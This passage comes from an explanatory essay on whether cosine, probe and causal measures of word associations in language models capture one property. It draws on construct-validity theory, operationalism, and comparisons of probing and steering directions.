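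Researchers also disagree about the validity of the IAT itself, specifically about how much of the variance in its scores is a method effect. Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello, who defend the test, measured several attitudes by several methods in a 2018 study and concluded that people have implicit attitudes distinct from the ones they report. In *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, their critic Schimmack fitted a simplified version of their model, in which 43% of the variance in the race IAT reflects the implicit attitude. When Schimmack added a factor for what the IAT and its variants share because they work in the same way, the model fitted the data better and that share fell to 22%.

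The race Implicit Association Test (IAT) and a shorter version of it correlate at 0.52. In Bar-Anan and Vianello's model, almost none of this correlation comes from the shared procedure, but Schimmack objects that earlier research had already found other influences on IAT scores. Agreement between two cosine scores raises the same question of how much comes from their shared procedure.

Even a perfect measure of the attitude would correlate with the race IAT at only √0.22 = 0.47 if 22% of the variance in IAT scores is valid, or 0.66 if 43% is. These percentages describe differences between individuals, whereas Caliskan and colleagues compared WEAT with average results for groups of people. Averaging removes much of the error in individual scores, so the dispute over the percentages weakens their check less than it might seem to. However, averaging would not remove a method effect that pushed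 everyone's score in the same direction.

Van der Wal and colleagues recommend collecting human data on the same task the model performs, for example by having people choose between "he" and "she" as in WinoBias. People may hide their biases when a test is this direct, so the researchers also suggest using indirect tests like the IAT. Even with good human data, nobody knows how closely a network's associations should match those of people. And if a company has retrained its network to remove a stereotype, the network ought to differ from people, so a poor match with human data would not mean the measure is bad.

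## The case that the measures capture different properties

On the third answer, the three internal measures capture different properties, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. The causal and behavioural answers both depend on the assumption that the measures are attempts to measure one thing, in which case a disagreement means at least one is wrong. For comparison, a library can record where it shelves a book, whether readers can find the book in the catalogue, and how often they borrow it. If a book is easy to find but never borrowed, that doesn't mean the catalogue is wrong.

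On this view, the measures of the association between "nurse" and "female" likewise capture different properties. A cosine score describes geometry (where the vectors lie), a probe score describes readability (how well a classifier could infer gender from the hidden state), and a causal score describes use (how much the output depends on that information). If retraining lowers the cosine score but not the causal score, the results are consistent, because the retraining moved the vector without changing how much the output depends on the gender information. The company still has to decide which property it cares about, but that depends on its aims, and no reference standard could settle it.

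Defenders of the view that the measures capture different properties need a reason to expect the scores to disagree even when every procedure works perfectly. Showing that the three procedures compute different quantities is not enough, because different quantities can measure the same property. A mile run and a treadmill test, for example, both measure fitness.

### One word for many operations

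The view has a precedent in physics. Percy Bridgman's experiments reached record pressures at which existing gauges failed, so he had to devise new ones and ask whether they still measured the same thing. In 1927 he concluded that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. On this view, the length of a table, measured with a ruler, and the distance to the moon, measured by timing light, are strictly speaking two concepts and should have two names. If two operations give the same numbers wherever both can be applied, Bridgman thought this was only a "practical justification for retaining the same name".

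Researchers can easily assume that measures with the same name share a construct. Joshi and colleagues describe this mistake in interpretability generally, where words such as "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. The word "association" covers at least as wide a range of operations. Even a single vector can change its role within one study. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a vector whose length matters when researchers add it to hidden states at full length, but not when they rescale it before removing its direction.

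Few philosophers now accept Bridgman's doctrine in its strict form. *Operationism again* recounts Bertrand Russell's 1928 objection that if a ruler and triangulation measure different concepts, then so do two different rulers, or one ruler used on two occasions. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines its concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure is valid, because it cannot fail to measure that concept. Carl Hempel feared that concepts would multiply endlessly, when science aims for a small number of concepts linked by laws.

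The case for different properties needs only the weaker claim that researchers must show, rather than assume, that two procedures measure the same thing. That claim survives these objections. Physicists can show this for length and temperature because the methods agree and a theory explains why. The three measures of association often disagree, even about the same word in the same network, and researchers have not yet shown that they measure the same property. But noise and poor procedure could also produce disagreement, so it remains an open question whether the properties differ. The algebra of probes provides a better argument that they do.

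### Why the best probe points away from the mean difference

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they began to train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of equal size, 1 and −1, even though the second contains no brain signal. An engineer needs these weights to decode a paralysed patient's intentions, but a surgeon who used them to locate the source of the signal might cut in the wrong place.

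A probe for gender has to respond to the difference between female and male hidden states but not to other variation among them, and these two requirements favor different weights. The mean difference is the best direction for meeting the first. Meeting the second shifts the weights away from directions in which hidden states vary a lot for other reasons.

Let Δμ be the mean difference, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each entry of the hidden state varies among examples of the same class and how the entries vary together. (The derivation assumes that Σ is the same for both classes.) If a probe has weights w, its average scores for the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and its scores within a class have a variance of wᵀΣw. The separation between the classes, in standard deviations, is

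d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

At the best w, a tiny change in w changes the top and the bottom of this fraction in the same proportion. That is possible only if Σw points in the same direction as Δμ, so the best probe is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the hidden states in each class are normally distributed, no other score has a higher AUROC, and the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Multiplying this probe by Σ gives back Δμ. Haufe and colleagues prove a more general result that uses the covariance of all the hidden states, without separating the classes. That covariance equals Σ plus a term from the gap between the class averages. Multiplying the extra term by the probe gives another multiple of Δμ, so the full covariance times the probe also points along Δμ. The probe and Δμ contain the same information about the classes once the covariance is known, but they point in different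 directions unless Δμ lies along a principal axis of the scatter within each class.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. The mean difference is (1, 1), and within each class the entries have variances of 4 and 0.25 and no covariance. Dividing each entry of the mean difference by its variance gives a probe of (0.25, 4), which relies almost entirely on the second entry because that entry is less noisy. The probe's cosine with the mean difference is 0.75. Suppose also that the later layers respond only to the first entry.

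| Direction | Separation d′ | AUROC | Change in output after a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (0.25, 4) | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference (1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The probe separates the classes much better, and the mean difference is more than ten times as effective at changing the output. Both results are free of error because the example gives exact averages and variances. Even among hidden states of the same class, scores along the two directions correlate at only 0.47. A researcher who saw such a low correlation between two measures of an association would probably blame noise or a bad procedure.

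However, the last column depends on an arbitrary choice about what the later layers respond to. If they responded only to the second entry, a push along the probe would change the output by 1.00 and a push along the mean difference again by 0.71, so the probe would be the better direction for steering. The algebra explains why the best probe differs from the mean difference, but finding out which of them a real network responds to takes an experiment.

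### The experiment of Sadeghi and Becker

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker published the most careful comparison of this kind so far. Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between the two,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. With λ at zero, this is the best probe derived above. As λ grows, it swamps the differences between the variances, and the direction approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, because hidden states have very different scales in different models. In the two-entry example τ is 2.125, and the directions behave like this:

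| λ | AUROC | Change in output after a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| τ | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 10τ | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Mean difference | 0.75 | 0.71 |

In practice the best probe has λ above zero. A real Σ has thousands of rows and columns, and Sadeghi and Becker had to estimate it from fewer examples than that, so their estimate has no inverse. A moderate λ keeps the probe from relying on entries that vary little in the sample only by chance.

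The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each network. For truthfulness, they tested whether each direction could separate true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. They then measured how steering the model changed the margin between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, the probe used Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

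They measured the side effect of steering on 200 neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. To compare the directions at an equal side effect, they took the small divergence produced by a fixed push along the mean difference, and pushed along each direction just hard enough to match it.

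The table lists the values of λ that were indistinguishable from the best one, meaning within one standard error of it. The probe and the steering prompt used somewhat different texts in the main experiment and matching texts in a control experiment.

| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Best for probing, matched texts | Best for steering, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
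| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | τ to 3τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | τ to 3τ | 100τ |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.3τ to τ | 3τ to 10τ |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 32τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 3τ to 10τ | 32τ to 316τ |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 3τ | 10τ to the mean difference |

In all six combinations, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that probed best. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. A sweep over ten depths in each model gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. The result also held in the four cases where Sadeghi and Becker could repeat the comparison by rotating the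 hidden state instead of adding to it.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it had about the same effect (99% to 111%), and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But most of this advantage came from the difference in texts. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

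The most striking case is Gemma, whose mean difference is barely better than chance as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Steering along the mean difference nevertheless changes Gemma's behaviour about as much as it changes the other models'. Earlier studies had found the opposite pattern in many probes, which were accurate but hardly changed behaviour when used for steering. Since each method can succeed where the other fails, it is hard to argue that either probing or steering is simply a noisier version of the other.

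Sadeghi and Becker also tested a simple explanation of the steering results, that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. If so, a direction's effect, relative to that of the mean difference, should equal its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how much harder the budget allows it to push. Directions near the probe end have cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 and can push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so they should steer weakly. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or more in all six cases. But the predictions were too low for some effects, especially in Gemma, where the direction at τ had 64% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness instead of the predicted 33%, so other parts of the push must sometimes matter too.

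### How far the result reaches

The study covers only a few concepts in three models, mostly at one layer per model, and considers one direction at a time. The probes come from a formula, so the result may not carry over to probes trained by logistic regression, which can find a different direction when there are fewer examples than vector entries. Sadeghi and Becker also measured changes in margins and log-odds, which can shift without changing the model's answer. Two pushes that disturb neutral sentences equally may still differ in how much they disturb the task. For truthfulness, they fitted and tested the directions on different questions from the same dataset.

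The probe and the mean difference differ less in their steering effects for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models factual questions and fitted directions for whether any of six answers was correct. They then steered the models toward "unknown" to make them say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, steering along the probe raised the rate of "I don't know" by 32 percentage points in Llama, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The probe was almost as effective as the mean difference in Qwen (28 points compared with 30) and equally effective in Gemma (18 points for both).

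Sadeghi and Becker found an anomaly in Gemma with the matched texts for truthfulness. When they removed an instruction from the prompt, the effect of the mean difference fell by about two thirds, and the direction at τ then steered 30% better than the mean difference. The best directions for steering were still further along the family than the best ones for probing, but a rule of probing with one end of the family and steering with the other would have given a bad result. The general finding is that the two optima differ, but the position of the steering optimum varies with the prompt, the layer and the way of steering.

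Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so they applied the map from the first model to the second. A probe scores hidden states, so using it in the second model requires mapping that model's hidden states back to the first. They therefore applied the transpose of the reverse map to the probe. The transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons.

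That gap is weaker evidence than it seems. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe can lose much of its separation and still score well. On a scale without this ceiling, the probe did better in nine of the 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the map, which fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral ones. Swapping the rules gave more informative results. Gemma's mean difference did not steer the other models at all when it was carried into them as if it were a probe, but it had 62% to 81% of the effect of their own mean differences when it was carried as a displacement. Probes and steering vectors are lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different kinds of object and have to be translated differently.

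### An inner product that unites the directions

The best argument that the measures capture the same property also starts from this difference in kind. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. In the first, word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all differ along one direction. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the three directions are the same if one measures angles properly.

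The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule that combines them into one number. The usual cosine uses the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Other inner products put a matrix M between the vectors and compute uᵀMv, which gives different lengths and angles.

The dot product has no special status as a way to compare word vectors at a language model's last layer. The model scores each possible next word by the dot product of the final hidden state and that word's vector, and training depends only on the probabilities these scores produce. One can stretch and skew all the word vectors and make a compensating change to all the hidden states without altering any probability, but the cosine between two word vectors may change completely.

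Park and colleagues therefore choose a *causal inner product*, under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are at right angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

Suppose, in an invented example with two-entry vectors, that word pairs differ by (1, 0) when only gender changes from male to female, and by (1, 1) when only language changes from English to French. The hidden state's product with (1, 0) is the log-odds of "queen" over "king", so (1, 0) is a perfect probe for gender. But adding (1, 0) to the hidden state also raises the log-odds of French by 1. To change gender alone, one has to add (1, −1), whose product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. The direction that measures gender therefore differs from the direction that changes only gender,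 and their ordinary cosine is 0.71.

Each hidden state can be rewritten as two numbers, its log-odds for gender and its log-odds for language. The steering vector (1, −1) then becomes (1, 0), because it raises the gender log-odds by 1 and leaves the language log-odds unchanged. The gender probe is also (1, 0), because its output is the gender log-odds. The two vectors now coincide, although the model's predictions have not changed. The same result holds in the original coordinates if the inner product is defined by the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Under this inner product, gender and language are at right angles, and multiplying the gender probe by M gives the steering vector.

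According to the theorem, this works in general, with one matrix for all concepts. The theorem requires, for every concept, enough separable concepts to span the whole space, which means several thousand in a modern model. It covers only binary concepts whose value can be determined from the next word. To find the matrix in practice, Park and colleagues also assume that, for words drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are statistically independent. With this assumption and a further choice, for which they say they have no principle, they arrive at the inverse of the covariance of the word vectors. Their measuring direction is also an idealized probe, since a trained probe can pick up attributes that are merely correlated with the concept.

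In tests on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, word pairs shared a direction for 26 of 27 concepts. The direction for French versus Spanish separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the direction for gender did not. Multiplying the gender direction by the matrix gave a vector that raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". A large enough push along this vector made "queen" the most likely word after "Long live the".

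Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under their inner product, but this is weaker support. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a follow-up study, which had used the same transformation, but with categories made of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin". These categories were also nearly at right angles, as were joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions. The same happened even with untrained word vectors. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the transformation strengthens this tendency. Right angles alone are therefore poor evidence that the matrix is the correct one, though this criticism does not affect the theorem or the steering results.

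### Whether the two results conflict

The 2026 findings are consistent with the theorem. In the model's own coordinates, Park and colleagues use different vectors for measuring and intervening, and the two coincide only after the transformation. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to the hidden state skips this transformation and should expect results like the weak steering that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. Their derivation has the same form, with a covariance matrix that turns the probe into the mean difference.

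So the low ordinary cosine between a probe and a steering vector is not evidence that they represent different things, which removes one argument for the different-properties view. In the example with "king" and "queen", the two directions were different in one set of coordinates and identical in another, even though there was only one gender concept.

However, the theorem does not show that a single matrix would unite the directions Sadeghi and Becker tested. It applies to the last layer, and Park and colleagues say that they do not address earlier layers. Truthfulness does not fit their definition either, since no pair of words differs only in being true. For a single concept, some inner product makes the probe and the steering vector coincide whenever they are less than 90 degrees apart. The stronger claim is that the same inner product does so for every concept. Sadeghi and Becker did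 not test this, because they estimated a separate covariance for each concept. A test would estimate one matrix at a middle layer, without using concept labels, and check whether it turns the best probes for many concepts into the best steering vectors.

Even if such a matrix existed, readability and use would remain different properties at a middle layer. In the earlier two-entry example, the probe and the mean difference stayed the same whether the later layers responded to the first entry, the second or neither. The hidden states alone don't determine which of these is true, because it depends on the rest of the network. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by working at the last layer, where the output is computed directly from the hidden state. Readability and use coincide there because their ideal probe reads exactly the information the model uses to choose between "king" and "queen".

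Even at the last layer, a probe and a causal measure that use the same direction can still disagree, depending on the intervention. In GPT-2, the logit difference between "she" and "he" was 1.98 after "The nurse said that" and −2.57 after "The man said that". If a researcher adds a steering vector at the last layer that raises this difference by 1, it rises by 1 for every sentence. If the causal score is the size of this change, every occupation gets the same score, so the scores cannot correlate with the probe's readings. If the researcher instead removes the gender information by setting the difference to zero, it changes by −1.98 and 2.57, which are exactly the probe's readings with the signs reversed.

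### What can still count as an error

Gillies's objection to Bridgman could also be raised against this view. If every disagreement shows only that the measures capture different properties, no measure can ever be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining each property more broadly than the procedure that measures it. If readability means how well the best linear classifier could do, a particular probe can be a bad measure of it. For example, Gemma's mean difference, used as a probe for truthfulness, gets an AUROC of 0.60, which would suggest that the concept is barely readable, but another direction reaches 0.97. Similarly, a researcher who steers along a poorly chosen direction may underestimate how much the network uses a concept.

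This defence is weaker for geometry. Rewriting the hidden states in new coordinates changes neither a classifier's best possible accuracy nor the network's output. But it can change the cosine, which went from 0.71 to 0 in the example with gender and language. Unless there is a reason to prefer one inner product, a cosine score depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the network. Readability and use are more plausibly properties of the network itself.

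Hempel's worry about endless concepts also applies here, because ablation, patching and steering are different operations and each could be said to measure its own property. A sensible rule is to separate two properties only when we can explain why perfect measures of them would disagree, as the covariance explains the gap between probing and steering. Without such an explanation, disagreement should still count against the measures.

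The properties also constrain one another, because later layers cannot use information that the hidden state doesn't contain. Suppose ablating gender at some layer changes the model's pronouns, but even flexible, well-trained classifiers cannot detect gender in the original hidden states. Saying that ablation and classifiers measure different properties would not explain this result. Either the ablation removed something other than gender, or the classifiers missed gender information that was there.

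## The case for judging measures together, with no single standard

When an ablation and a set of classifiers give contradictory results about gender, a researcher has to look at other evidence to decide which to doubt. Supporters of no single standard think researchers who measure associations are always in this position, because checking an intervention requires probes, and behavioural tests can disagree with one another. If researchers made any one measure the standard, they would stop noticing its errors, because every disagreement would count against the other measure.

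Researchers can instead treat the association as a construct that no measure captures fully. They then trust a measure to the extent that its scores match what a theory of associations predicts, across many kinds of results.

### A construct and its net of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed this approach for psychologists who have no fully valid criterion, since testing each criterion against a better one would never end. In one of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, but counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings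 all correlate, Cronbach and Meehl would conclude that they all measure some common factor, and would not treat the ratings as the standard.

They also imagine a test, X, that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety commits one to further predictions. Ratings of a student's tenseness by his fraternity brothers should correlate with X, and they do, at .45. X also correlates at .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Ambitious students might also sweat over a failed exam, so X could measure ambition instead, but it has almost no correlation with social class or career goals. These near-zero correlations are as useful as the others because they rule out a rival explanation.

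Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws around a construct its nomological network. Some laws connect the construct to things people can observe, and some connect it to other constructs. For the association between "nurse" and "female", one law might be that the association grows stronger when the training text mentions more female nurses. Another might be that a stronger association makes "she" more probable after "The nurse said that". A third might be that "midwife" has a similar association, and a fourth that the strength of the association does not depend on how common the word "nurse" is. A researcher can test each law with a cosine, probe or causal score.

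On this account, two procedures measure the same thing if the laws tie them to the same construct, even if nobody has compared them directly. Physicists apply one concept of temperature to the sun and to a gas in a room because a single theory covers both, although the methods for measuring them do not overlap. Bridgman would have treated the two temperatures as separate concepts.

When two tests correlate weakly, further results are needed to narrow down what is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl recall a distinction that the psychologist Harold Gulliksen drew about coaching, which also applies to retraining a network. If coaching improves children's schoolwork as well as their test scores, the scores are rising as they should, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Suppose a company retrains its network and the cosine score for "nurse" falls.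 If pronoun choices, résumé ratings and causal scores all stay the same, the retraining looks like coaching that improves only test scores.

A drawback of this approach is that people can only agree that a measure is valid if they accept roughly the same nomological net. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. "Association" is ambiguous in the same way, since one researcher may mean anything the neural network learned from its training text and another may mean only what the network uses. Researchers still have to say which they mean, even without a standard measure.

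### What a score is valid for

Samuel Messick, a specialist in educational testing, went further in 1989. He held that researchers validate the interpretation and use of a test's scores, an idea Michael Kane later developed (Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). On this view, a researcher can ask whether a cosine score of 0.25 for "nurse" is good evidence that the training text linked nurses with women, and separately whether it is good evidence that the model will write "she", but it makes no sense to ask whether the cosine measure itself is valid. The answers to the two questions may differ, and the labour statistics and word counts that help answer the first are of little use for the second.

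Messick included the ethical consequences of using a score among the things to evaluate. Freiesleben sides with critics who think this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Freiesleben also objects that an account centred on inferences does little to help researchers work out what the construct is, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's net for that reason. But the two ideas fit together well enough, because researchers can use the net to work out what the association should be related to and Messick's question to decide which of those relations matter for a particular claim.

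Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this tradition to the study of fairness in computer systems. Such systems often rely on constructs nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, and Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the systems' harms to a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization. They also argue that fairness is an essentially contested construct. In their view, people who seem to disagree about which formula for fairness is correct really disagree about what fairness is. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies their framework to language models that grade other models' answers, Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, including convergent, discriminant, predictive and hypothesis validity, the last meaning whether the scores support what researchers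 already know about the construct.

Van der Wal and colleagues extend the argument to bias in language models. They write that there are currently no "gold standard" measures to compare new ones with, so they recommend judging a measure by a pattern of correlations like the one in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. They expect measures of the same bias to correlate at least weakly, but report that many do not. They also suggest testing whether a measure gives a higher score to a model deliberately made more biased.

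### Splitting a score into trait, method and error

Judging a pattern by eye leaves room for wishful reading, so psychologists have looked for statistical models that could do it for them. The most natural one assumes that each score has three parts:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

The trait part of a score is the same whichever method the researcher uses, and the method part has the same kind of influence on scores for every trait the method measures. A computer searches for the trait's weight, a, the method's weight, b, and the correlations among traits and among methods that reproduce the observed matrix. If traits, methods and scores all have a variance of 1 and traits are unrelated to methods, a² is the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait and b² is the share that comes from the method. Psychologists call this the correlated trait, correlated method model. It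 treats all the methods alike, so it seems to meet the needs of someone who wants no single standard.

The data may not determine the answer. Statisticians call a model identified if only one set of values reproduces the correlations. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (Eid, 2000) cites proofs that this model is not always identified, for example when all the scores that depend on the same trait or method do so equally strongly. The invented matrix of 100 occupations has a similar symmetry, because all three associations have the same correlations. This table gives two solutions for it, both of which reproduce all 36 correlations exactly.

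| Measure | Trait, method and error if the associations are unrelated | Trait, method and error if the associations correlate at .30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 34%, 60%, 6% | 48%, 46%, 6% |
| Probe | 60%, 35%, 5% | 86%, 9%, 5% |
| Causal | 7%, 15%, 78% | 10%, 12%, 78% |

In the first solution, the cosine score is mainly method. In the second, it is slightly more trait than method, and the probe looks excellent. The solutions differ in how they explain the correlation of .10 between, say, a cosine score for gender and a probe score for danger. The first attributes it to overlap between the methods. The second attributes it to a real relation between the associations, which the methods partly cancel in the case of the cosine and probe. Any correlation between the associations from 0 to .30 works equally well, and scoring more occupations would not help, because both solutions already fit perfectly.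 ("Error" here means anything peculiar to a single score, which is why the causal measure has 78% although its reliability is .70.)

Real matrices are less symmetrical, but the model often fails on them too. Estimation may not converge, or it may produce an impossible result, such as a negative variance. Fan and Lance (2016), in *A Reformulated Correlated Trait–Correlated Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data*, rewrote the model to give usable results more often. But rewriting the model cannot help when the correlations are consistent with several solutions.

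Other ways to avoid the problem require assumptions that would be hard to defend for neural networks. One model drops the method factors and lets errors correlate between scores from the same method, but it cannot represent an influence shared by two methods, such as the cosine and the probe both depending on the same vectors. Another assumes that method effects sum to zero for each person tested. Applied to words, this means that if the cosine measure overstated the association of "nurse", the probe and causal measures would together have to understate it by the same amount, with all three on the same scale.

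### Naming a reference method

Eid's solution is to stop treating the methods alike. The analyst chooses one method as the comparison standard, and the model has a factor for every trait and for every method except the standard. It is therefore called the correlated trait, correlated method minus one model.

It starts from the true scores, meaning scores with the random error removed. Suppose the analyst chooses the causal measure as the reference. The model predicts each word's true cosine score for gender from its true causal score for gender. Whatever the prediction accounts for counts as shared with the reference, and the remainder counts as specific to the cosine method. Eid calls the shared proportion the consistency coefficient and treats it as a measure of convergent validity. If the relation is a straight line, the coefficient is the square of the correlation after correction for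 noise. For the cosine measure in the invented matrix, it is

.31² = .10 with the causal measure as the reference

.63² = .40 with the probe as the reference

Depending on which measure is the reference, the cosine measure shares either 10% or 40% of its reliable variance with it, and the remaining 90% or 60% is a method effect. Both results come from the same 100 occupations and the same correlations. The reference has no method factor, so either the causal measure or the probe would appear free of method effects if the analyst chose it as the reference.

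The split between shared and specific variance cannot favour one reference over another, because it is a regression that can be computed for any pair. The full model can be tested against data because it assumes, for instance, that the cosine score for gender is related to the reference score for prestige only through the association with gender. That implies a correlation of .05 between those two scores if the causal measure is the reference and .23 if the probe is. The correlation in the matrix is .10, so the causal reference fits better on this point. But it fits better because causal scores for different associations are nearly unrelated to one another, which would also be true of three scores that measured three irrelevant things. A good fit is therefore evidence that the model's assumptions suit the chosen reference, but not that the reference measures the association.

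The model that is easiest to estimate requires choosing one measure as the reference, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to do without a standard. The best response is probably to run the analysis with each measure as the reference in turn and keep the conclusions that hold every time. In the invented matrix, the cosine and probe measures share more with each other than either does with the causal measure, whichever is the reference. But the estimate of how much of the cosine score reflects "the association" depends on which measure is chosen.

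Cronbach and Meehl expected to find only upper and lower limits on how much of a test's variance is relevant to the construct. If theorists define creativity as independent of arithmetic knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16% of the creativity test's variance is irrelevant. If it also correlates at .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative guess is that at least 36% is relevant. The same reasoning applies to the cosine score for gender. It correlates at .60 with the cosine score for prestige, so if the prestige score has nothing to do with gender, at least 36% of the gender score's variance is irrelevant. It correlates at .55 with the probe score for gender, which suggests that at least 30% is relevant, unless the two agree for some irrelevant reason. On these assumptions, the relevant share is between 30%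 and 64%, which is a wide range, but the researcher can reach it without assuming that any of the measures is perfect.

### What causes the score

The most serious objection comes from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, who argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their definition does not include correlations with other tests, which the approach described here relies on.

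Correlations are not enough to validate a measure. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability, vocabulary, arithmetic and years of schooling, just as a reading test should. This happens because older children have bigger feet and read better. Comparing only children of the same age would reveal the mistake, but a researcher has to think of that comparison, and there may always be another common cause that nobody has considered. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons*, makes a related point about language models that label texts for social scientists. A model can agree with human coders and still reach its labels through something merely correlated with the construct, so agreement shows that the model is a reliable coder but doesn't establish that its labels are valid.

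Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, we have to ask what causes the score to be high for "nurse" and low for "mechanic". For the cosine measure, the cause is the positions of the word vectors, which result from training on a large body of text. If "association" means only closeness between vectors, the score is valid almost by definition. If it means a link that the network uses when it writes, the case for the score's validity is much weaker. The training text may have both moved the vectors and created the link, in which case the two will correlate without either causing the other, as children's shoe size and reading ability do.

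The hidden state causes a probe's score, but the researcher's labelled examples determine which aspects of the hidden state affect the score. If the female examples mentioned hospitals more often than the male ones, talk of hospitals could raise the score for "nurse".

The causal measure seems to have an advantage because it is the only one of the three that uses an intervention, and so the only one that establishes a cause. The intervention shows that changing the hidden state changes the output, whereas Borsboom and colleagues would ask for evidence that differences in the association produce differences in the score. If an association is the dependence of later layers on gender information, then it is at least one of the causes of the causal score, which no one can say with confidence about the other two scores. That is a good argument for giving the causal measure extra weight, but it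 depends on having already decided what an association is.

A researcher can get closer to the test the definition calls for by changing the association and watching the scores. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, but anyone with enough computing power can train ten copies of a small network, each on text with a different proportion of female nurses. Measures whose scores rise with that proportion pass something close to a causal test. But changing the text changes the vectors, what a probe can read and what the network uses at the same time. A rising cosine score would show that the text affects the score, but not that it does so through the association. Showing that would require an independent sign of the association, and there is no standard to provide one.

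The requirement that the attribute exist is also hard to meet. Freiesleben finds it hard to say what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Interpretability researchers have had more success with narrow attributes, such as a model's representation of Paris or of addition. The link between "nurse" and "female" is similarly narrow, so the causal account is more plausible for it than for reasoning. However, if geometry, readability and use are separate properties, "association" may name three attributes, and researchers can't determine whether the association causes a score until they specify which one they mean.

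### How thermometers improved without a standard

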